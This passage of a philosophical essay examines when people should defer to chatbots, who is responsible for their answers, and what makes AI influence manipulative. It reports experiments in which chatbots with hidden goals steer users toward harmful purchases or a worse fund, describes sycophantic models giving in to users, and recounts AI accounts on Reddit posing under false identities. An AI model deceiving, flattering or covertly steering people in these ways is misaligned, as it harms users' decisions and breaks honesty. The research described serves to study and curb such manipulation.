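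Other objections apply whatever the training goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the beliefs people attribute to language models are much less stable than those of humans or animals, because a change of context easily alters them. A model may also treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Smolin and Wilder found something similar when they had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on the reasoning it had produced beforehand. If there is a belief about the case, it may therefore belong partly to one conversation and not to the model as a whole.

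Sparrow and Flenady object that ChatGPT can't act on what it says. They compare it to a two-year-old, described by Brandom, who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child doesn't really mean it, because she doesn't grasp what it would commit her to do. Similarly, they argue, ChatGPT can output that red is not green but can't stop at a red light. That part of the argument has weakened now that AI agents carry out tasks. The agent in Anthropic's experiment, for example, ran the analyses it argued for, though nobody can hold it responsible for them, so that part of the objection remains.

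But believing a claim is different from being responsible for it. A five-year-old has beliefs about medicine, but people wouldn't let her vouch for a dose. Stella doesn't believe her lesson on evolution, but as a teacher she is responsible for its accuracy. So someone who holds the assurance view could still deny that chatbots testify, even if researchers proved that they have beliefs. Lackey's view would still allow Anna to learn from chatbots' words if they were proved to have none.

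### Disagreeing with a chatbot

Suppose Anna remembers the limit as 3 grams, and her friend, who is equally good at such things, remembers it as 4. Philosophers would call the friend Anna's epistemic peer. Many people think a chatbot has no real opinion, so it may seem odd to count its answer as disagreement.

The arithmetic is the same whatever we call the chatbot's answer. Suppose that one of the two figures is right, that Anna started with no reason to favour either, and that her memory is right 80 per cent of the time. If her friend remembers the other figure, is also right 80 per cent of the time, and makes errors independently of hers, the two memories cancel out and Anna should be 50 per cent confident in each figure. The same applies to two equally reliable thermometers that disagree. If the chatbot gives the other figure and is right 95 per cent of the time, its answer has a likelihood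 ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, against 4 for her memory. The odds that the chatbot is right are then 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83 per cent.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses a rival approach called preemption, on which Anna should set aside her own reasons and adopt the answer of a source that is reliably better than she is. She would then be 95 per cent confident in 4 grams. The argument for this is that giving weight to a worse source alongside a better one can only lower accuracy. Both approaches favour the chatbot's figure here, but preemption puts the risk that it is wrong at 5 per cent and the other approach puts it at 17 per cent, a large difference if a mistake means an overdose.

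Lange rejects some philosophers' requirement that an authority have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements, because Lange finds it very plausible that AI systems already act as authorities. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) attributes a similar position to Hauswald, who argues that AI can be an authority in a functional sense because the gap in knowledge between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson.

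Lange rejects preemption, partly because users may wrongly assume that an accurate system has already taken their own reasons into account. In its place Lange proposes that people defer to a reliable AI unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
2. There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
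4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If Anna has liver disease and didn't mention it, the fourth condition applies, and she shouldn't rely on a limit meant for healthy adults. The third condition applies if the leaflet in the packet gives a different figure.

Lange describes this as weighing all the evidence, but in ordinary cases it comes close to preemption, since a user who meets none of the four conditions defers. That may not be a problem. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment would have done best by weighing all the evidence correctly, but they weighed it incorrectly, and most participants in the age experiment would have done better to copy the AI. But *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions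 than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Copying is a good policy only when the AI is better than the person on the cases at hand, and someone has to know that in advance.

If Anna's friend hears her reasons and gives up the figure of 4 grams, that is evidence for 3 grams, because friends seldom give up a correct answer for a bad reason. Suppose the friend would give in 80 per cent of the time if Anna is right and 10 per cent of the time if she is wrong. If the friend gives in, the odds on 3 grams are then multiplied by 8. A chatbot's change of answer is harder to interpret. A sycophantic chatbot might give in 80 per cent of the time if Anna is right and 60 per cent if she is wrong, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. Anna would do better to ask again in a new conversation without mentioning her own figure. That removes the pressure to agree, although the model may still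 repeat a mistake it learned in training.

### Who answers for a wrong dose

If the pharmacist gives Anna a dangerous figure, Anna can complain to the pharmacist's employer, and the pharmacist can lose her licence. If the chatbot gives the same figure, Sparrow and Flenady think either a person is responsible or nobody is. Those who might vouch for the chatbot's answers include the designer, the manufacturer and the regulator. But it may be unfair to hold any of them responsible for a particular answer they never saw and could not have predicted.

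A developer can more fairly vouch for the system's general accuracy on a subject, though one that tells users to check every important answer has mostly declined to do so. Sparrow and Flenady don't require the developer to explain every step inside the machine. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgement has watched the system over time and found it reliable. A hospital, for example, vouches for a chatbot in this sense when it tests the chatbot on thousands of dose questions and then gives it to its nurses.

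A user who passes an answer on also vouches for it. If Anna tells her sister that the limit is 4 grams, she is making an ordinary assertion, and her sister can expect her to defend it. "The chatbot told me" might excuse Anna if the figure is wrong, but in Sparrow and Flenady's view it doesn't justify her claim unless she also has grounds for relying on the chatbot. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment unknowingly took on this responsibility for choices that a coin toss had largely determined.

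### How much depends on belief

Whether Anna has good reason to believe the figure depends on how reliable its source is. If the pharmacist and the chatbot are equally accurate about doses, and she knows it, their answers are equally good evidence. If the figure is wrong, what she can do about it depends on who is responsible. The chatbot's lack of beliefs makes little difference by itself to either reliability or responsibility.

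A source's lack of beliefs does change how Anna can find out whether it is reliable. A human speaker's reliability depends on whether she says what she believes and whether her beliefs on the subject are right. If each is true 95 per cent of the time, she is right in at least 90 per cent of cases. People have long experience of judging a speaker's sincerity from her motives and manner, and the accuracy of her beliefs from her training. If a chatbot has no beliefs, there is no sincerity to judge, and Anna has to find out directly how often its answers about doses are right. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke similarly argues that we should assess language models for credibility, not trustworthiness.

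If chatbots do have something like beliefs, it matters again whether they are sincere. A model could represent the correct limit as 4 grams and still agree with a user who insists on 6. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, an existing test of AI lying, already assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them. Evidence that a model has beliefs would mean that it could also mislead Anna about them. That evidence would therefore give her no new reason to trust the model's answer about paracetamol, but it might give researchers a way to detect when the model is misleading her.

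## When AI influence on belief is wrong

Suppose a supermarket's chatbot persuades Anna that the shop's own paracetamol works as well as a famous brand. Her belief is true. The chatbot gave her a good reason for it if it told her that both tablets contain the same dose of the same drug, but not if it made up a story that all her neighbours had switched. The supermarket may earn more from her in either case.

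AI influence on a belief raises three separate questions: whether the belief is accurate, whether the process that produced it respected the person's judgement, and who gains from it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from the process. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither side knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The outcome is harmful although nothing was wrong with the process. Manipulation, by contrast, harms people's control over their own decisions even when things turn out well for them.

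El-Sayed and colleagues call AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by giving them "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". They call it manipulative if it does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Many conversations contain both, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about her body.

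They add that arguments in technical language the listener can't follow are closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. The policy chatbots that made 37 claims in one conversation are a borderline case, because people could understand each claim but had no time to check most of them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. Their article *Online Manipulation* (2019) mentions that journalists discovered Facebook had let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager who saw such an advertisement could not tell why it had appeared at that moment.

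When the influence is AI-generated text, it is less clear what has to be hidden for it to count as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and how the text was produced as candidates. If hiding how the text was produced were enough, every unlabelled AI text, including an accurate bus timetable, would be manipulative.

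In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also argues that manipulation can be open. In one example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. If manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation whenever a buyer saw through it. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to spot tricks instead of acting against the people who use them. One could reply that the salesman has still attempted manipulation, but that reply doesn't cover the father, who hides nothing and succeeds.

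Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when a person dwells on something that matters little to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Noggle's newer "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure, such as nagging, that gets people to act against their better judgement.

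In the 1996 version, influence is manipulative only if the influencer considers the resulting state of mind faulty. Someone who argues for a conspiracy theory they believe is therefore mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the theory's falsehood matters whatever the speaker believes.

On Klenk's account, manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method shows the person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but later changed the word to indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan in great detail. On this account, even a true statement can be manipulative if the speaker chose it only because it works. The account is deliberately broad. It includes parents who distract a small child instead of reasoning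 with her, and Klenk doesn't assume that such influence is always wrong.

### Systems with no intentions

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, talked at length with the company's language model LaMDA and became convinced that it was sentient. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that Google did not intend to convince him of this. They therefore define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

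Under Noggle's account, nobody manipulated Lemoine, because nobody was trying to give him a false belief. The definition by Susser and colleagues also fits his case badly, since it concerns someone using technology to influence another person. Both accounts work well when a company secretly instructs a chatbot to promote something. The company then intends the influence, and the chatbot's lack of a mind does not excuse the company.

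Klenk's definition also requires an aim, but the blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* widens the question to any influence that is not accidental. Sycophancy fits this description even if nobody wanted it, because training rewards agreeable replies whether or not they contain good reasons. If only something with a mind can be indifferent, the indifference must be the developer's. A developer who knows that its model flatters people and releases it anyway is plainly indifferent, but one who looked for the problem and missed it may only have made a mistake.

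In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines deception and manipulation without reference to intention. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI-generated content than we usually apply to people.

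Tarsney's test, which treats an output as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe if they were better informed, can apply to LaMDA as easily as to a chatbot with secret instructions. But a misprinted bus timetable can also meet the test, and it seems odd to call an honest mistake deceptive. The test is more useful for deciding which outputs a developer should prevent than for deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Blame also depends on what the developer or the company running the chatbot intended, knew or failed to check.

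### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured the process and the outcome separately in nine studies for Google DeepMind. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided information. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

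To measure the process, the researchers had a language model check every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal.

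In the policy conversations, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the extra tactics made no significant difference. The results elsewhere were mixed. For supplements, the version with the tactics got more people to switch sides, and the version without them was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and maligning other groups was associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work. If Gemini appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, the tactic would appear to fail even if it had some effect.

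Counting tactics is also an imperfect measure of manipulation. According to Noggle, making a smoker afraid of lung cancer is not wrong if her fear fits the danger, but a count of appeals to fear would include it. A count could also miss manipulation in a reply made up entirely of carefully selected facts. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways AI can persuade people, but it was not one of the eight tactics counted.

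In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to imagine either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. To measure outcomes, they gave each decision one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the four options, exchanged at least ten turns with a chatbot running GPT-4o, and then rated the options again.

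One version of the chatbot was instructed to help the user. Another secretly earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the good option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the good option |
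|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent instead of 28.3 for the helpful chatbot, and 62.3 per cent instead of 61.4 for the one with a hidden goal. The gap between the two chatbots is large with both sets of figures. The list of tactics again added little.

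The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from manipulation. No group heard an open argument for a harmful option, and perhaps that would have worked just as well. Every group had a chatbot, so part of each gap may come from the helpful version steering people towards the good option. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by following poor advice.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, because most called the chatbots helpful. But nobody asked them directly whether the chatbot had a hidden motive. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of one without being asked, as did 29 per cent of those whose chatbot also had the tactics. The shares who noticed such signs may well have been higher.

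### A chatbot that sells the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice with a provably right answer. Participants at the University of Bayreuth's online experiment decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the savings at the end. For either provider:

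final value = (amount invested each period − purchase fee) × (1 − share taken at the end) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so which one pays more depends only on their fees and the amount invested. In an invented example, provider A charges €1 per purchase and takes 10 per cent at the end, while provider B charges €5 and takes 4 per cent. Someone who invests €100 each period should choose B, because, before growth, B leaves €91.20 of each €100 (95 × 0.96) and A leaves €89.10 (99 × 0.90). Someone who invests €50 should choose A, and at €65 the two are equal.

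The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, promoted a provider chosen at random. When it promoted the better provider, people who talked to it were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose that provider than people who got no advice. When it promoted the worse provider, they were 29.3 points less likely to choose the better one. These figures measure choices, but they probably reflect beliefs too, because people who want more money have little reason to choose the worse provider unless they believe it pays more.

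In another version, participants learned that their bank provided the chatbot and had a financial interest in their choice, but the chatbot's influence was no weaker. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which disclosing sponsorship also did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence. Human advisers working for commission steered people too, but the share of people led to the worse provider was 13.6 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot.

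A bank that uses a chatbot to sell customers the worse fund profits from giving them a false belief, which is hard to defend. Having disclosed its financial interest is a weak defence, because the disclosure didn't protect anyone here.

The bank is harder to judge when the draw favours the better fund. The customer ends up with a true belief and more money, and if the chatbot used only sound arguments, Noggle's account gives no reason to object. On Klenk's account, the bank is as manipulative as before, because it would have promoted the worse fund just as readily. Klenk's account seems right about the bank, since its advice was good only by luck. But this customer has much less to complain about than one who bought the worse fund, and the bank's indifference alone doesn't explain why.

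### Correcting someone who didn't ask

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot to improve an email in which she claims in passing that the moon landings were faked. The chatbot improves it and adds, unasked, the best evidence that the landings happened.

The best argument for correcting Anna is that a knowledgeable friend would do the same. A correction treats her as someone who can respond to evidence, as the conspiracy experiments suggest many people do. Saying nothing might also leave her thinking that the chatbot agreed. But Anna came for help with an email and didn't agree to a debate. A developer that decides which beliefs its chatbot will challenge may also influence millions of people, while a friend would influence only Anna, and the developer will sometimes be wrong.

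It seems acceptable for the chatbot to correct Anna once, with evidence and an easy way to decline further discussion. If her mistake were about a drug dose, keeping quiet would be worse. But if she says she doesn't want to discuss the moon and the chatbot keeps arguing, it has gone too far, even if every argument is sound. Influence can be wrong in this way without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that persisting with unwelcome rational arguments seems excessive but not manipulative.

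Secretly working the evidence into later conversations would be worse, because Anna can't decline something she hasn't noticed.

Some people would defend dishonest methods if they led to a true and important belief. Many philosophers accept that good consequences can sometimes outweigh the wrong of manipulation, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. That defence works only if honest methods would have failed. It is a weak defence of using dishonesty to talk people out of conspiracy theories, because telling GPT-4o to be truthful did not detectably reduce how well it argued people out of them.

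### The secret accounts on Reddit

The University of Zurich researchers who ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView in 2025 did not ask the forum's users for consent. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended.

In the researchers' defence, users of this forum ask strangers to change their minds, and the accounts gave them arguments. Human users are mostly anonymous too, and nobody checks their stories. People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, so a secret experiment can show more about how AI persuades people in ordinary life. The public has an interest in knowing this.

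None of this justifies the false identities. When an account posed as a rape victim, readers took its story as testimony from someone who had lived through the events. A real victim's story is evidence about what such an experience is like, but a language model could have produced the same story whatever the truth, so it deserved no weight as evidence. The deception was manipulative on all three accounts of manipulation because it was hidden, it gave readers false beliefs about the evidence, and it was used to persuade them whether or not it showed them any reasons.

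The case would be less clear if the accounts had posted only honest arguments without saying that an AI wrote them. Labeling a message as AI-written hardly changes how persuasive it is, so hiding the author probably changed few minds by itself. But the users had joined a forum with a rule about AI, and they were entitled to decide whether to argue with a machine or take part in research. Breaking that rule therefore wronged them, even if every belief they formed was true.

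### Accurate summaries that take a side

Any summary leaves things out. A developer can reasonably say that no account of the Seattle strike is perfectly neutral, that something has to come first, and that a reader who wants more can ask for it.

Philosophers have discussed the same defence of "nudges", which steer people's choices through how options are presented. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so perhaps she may as well start with whichever leads to the better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump someone competing with him for a job off the train just before the doors close. Similarly, having to select facts doesn't entitle a developer to select them for their effect on readers' politics.

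Whether a one-sided answer is wrong depends on what the reader asked for. If she asks for the best case for striking workers, a one-sided answer is what she wanted. If she asks what happened during the strike, she will probably assume that the summary includes whatever is most important, and a deliberate slant takes advantage of this assumption. If the slant is an unintended result of training, the developer is at most at fault for not looking for it.

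Tarsney's definition suggests a way to test whether a summary misleads readers. Researchers could give some people the summary and others a full set of sources with plenty of time to read them. If the two groups reached clearly different conclusions, the summary would be leading readers away from what they would think if better informed.

### Asking a chatbot what is right

Landes and colleagues found that people often follow a chatbot's advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Relying on a chatbot for a drug dose seems fine if the chatbot is accurate, but many people feel differently about relying on one to decide whether to keep a promise.

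The case for moral deference is that people judge badly when their own interests are involved. Someone who has promised to sell her uncle a laptop and then gets a better offer has a reason to find excuses for breaking the promise. An adviser with nothing to gain may see the matter more clearly. It would also be strange to accept help with small questions but refuse it with important ones, and people have long asked parents, priests and friends for moral advice.

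One objection to taking moral advice from a chatbot is that nobody can check its record in the usual way. A hospital can compare a chatbot's doses with a handbook, but there is no agreed reference for when someone may break a promise. Chatbots also often take the user's side in quarrels, which is a reason to distrust them in particular.

Another objection would apply even if the chatbot were always right. Someone who keeps her promise only because a chatbot told her to doesn't understand why she should. She may not recognise the next time she should keep one, and if someone asks why she changed her mind, she has no reason of her own to give.

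This is a good objection to copying a verdict, but not to asking for advice. If a chatbot points out that the uncle may have turned down other laptops, it has given her a reason she can understand and use again. Relying on a bare verdict is more defensible when she has to decide quickly or has good grounds to think her own judgement is biased.

Secretly steering people's moral views is harder to defend. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral values, the researchers chose the chatbot's side regardless of which side had the better reasons. This is close to what Klenk means by indifference.

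### Whether people will come to believe alike

Asking a chatbot can make each person more accurate while making the group's majority answer less accurate. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong one time in ten. When the chatbot is wrong, nobody in the group disagrees with it, so the mistake is less likely to be noticed.

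Burtell and Woodside expected AI to speed up changes in public opinion, because a system that talks to millions of people can influence them directly, without opinions having to spread from person to person. They also worried that automated accounts could make an idea look more popular than it is, leading people to conform to a majority that doesn't exist. They were speculating, and the evidence since then is mixed.

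Some experiments, including Conlon and Schwardmann's with an ordinary chatbot, suggest that chatbots bring people's views closer together. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts usually chose the option their agent favoured. The agents' preferences differed because they were set by coin flip, but in ordinary use many analysts may work with the same model. If that model favours the same option for all of them, most will choose it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

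Other results suggest that AI doesn't always make people's beliefs more alike. A sycophantic chatbot tells people with different views different things, and in Batista and Griffiths' model its users become certain of whatever they happened to guess. Eight weeks of using a covertly persuasive chatbot hardly changed anyone's view of basic income. Models can also give different answers to the same question in different conversations, which accidentally preserves some variety.

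None of these experiments followed a whole population over years, so they can't settle the question. Convergence seems most likely on matters such as the age of Anna's bridge, where people start with no opinion for the chatbot to agree with. That convergence is welcome if the answer is right. It seems less likely in politics, because people arrive with opinions and hear from many other sources.

If everyone comes to share a mistake, it may be hard to say who was wronged. Every conversation with a chatbot may have been honest and reasonable, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Developers could reduce the risk by having chatbots report disagreement among good sources, and users could help by consulting sources that don't depend on the same model.

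### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to substantially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the article, and the final law keeps most of its wording.

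The ban therefore doesn't cover a change in belief that leads to no decision. A slanted history of a strike would normally fall outside it, as would most flattery. The ban might apply to a bank whose chatbot deceived customers into buying a much worse fund, if their losses were large enough to count as significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues used a wider definition of harm in their experiments, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people can add up. They also argue that developers should look for manipulative tactics before releasing a model, when they can observe its behavior but not yet its effects on users.
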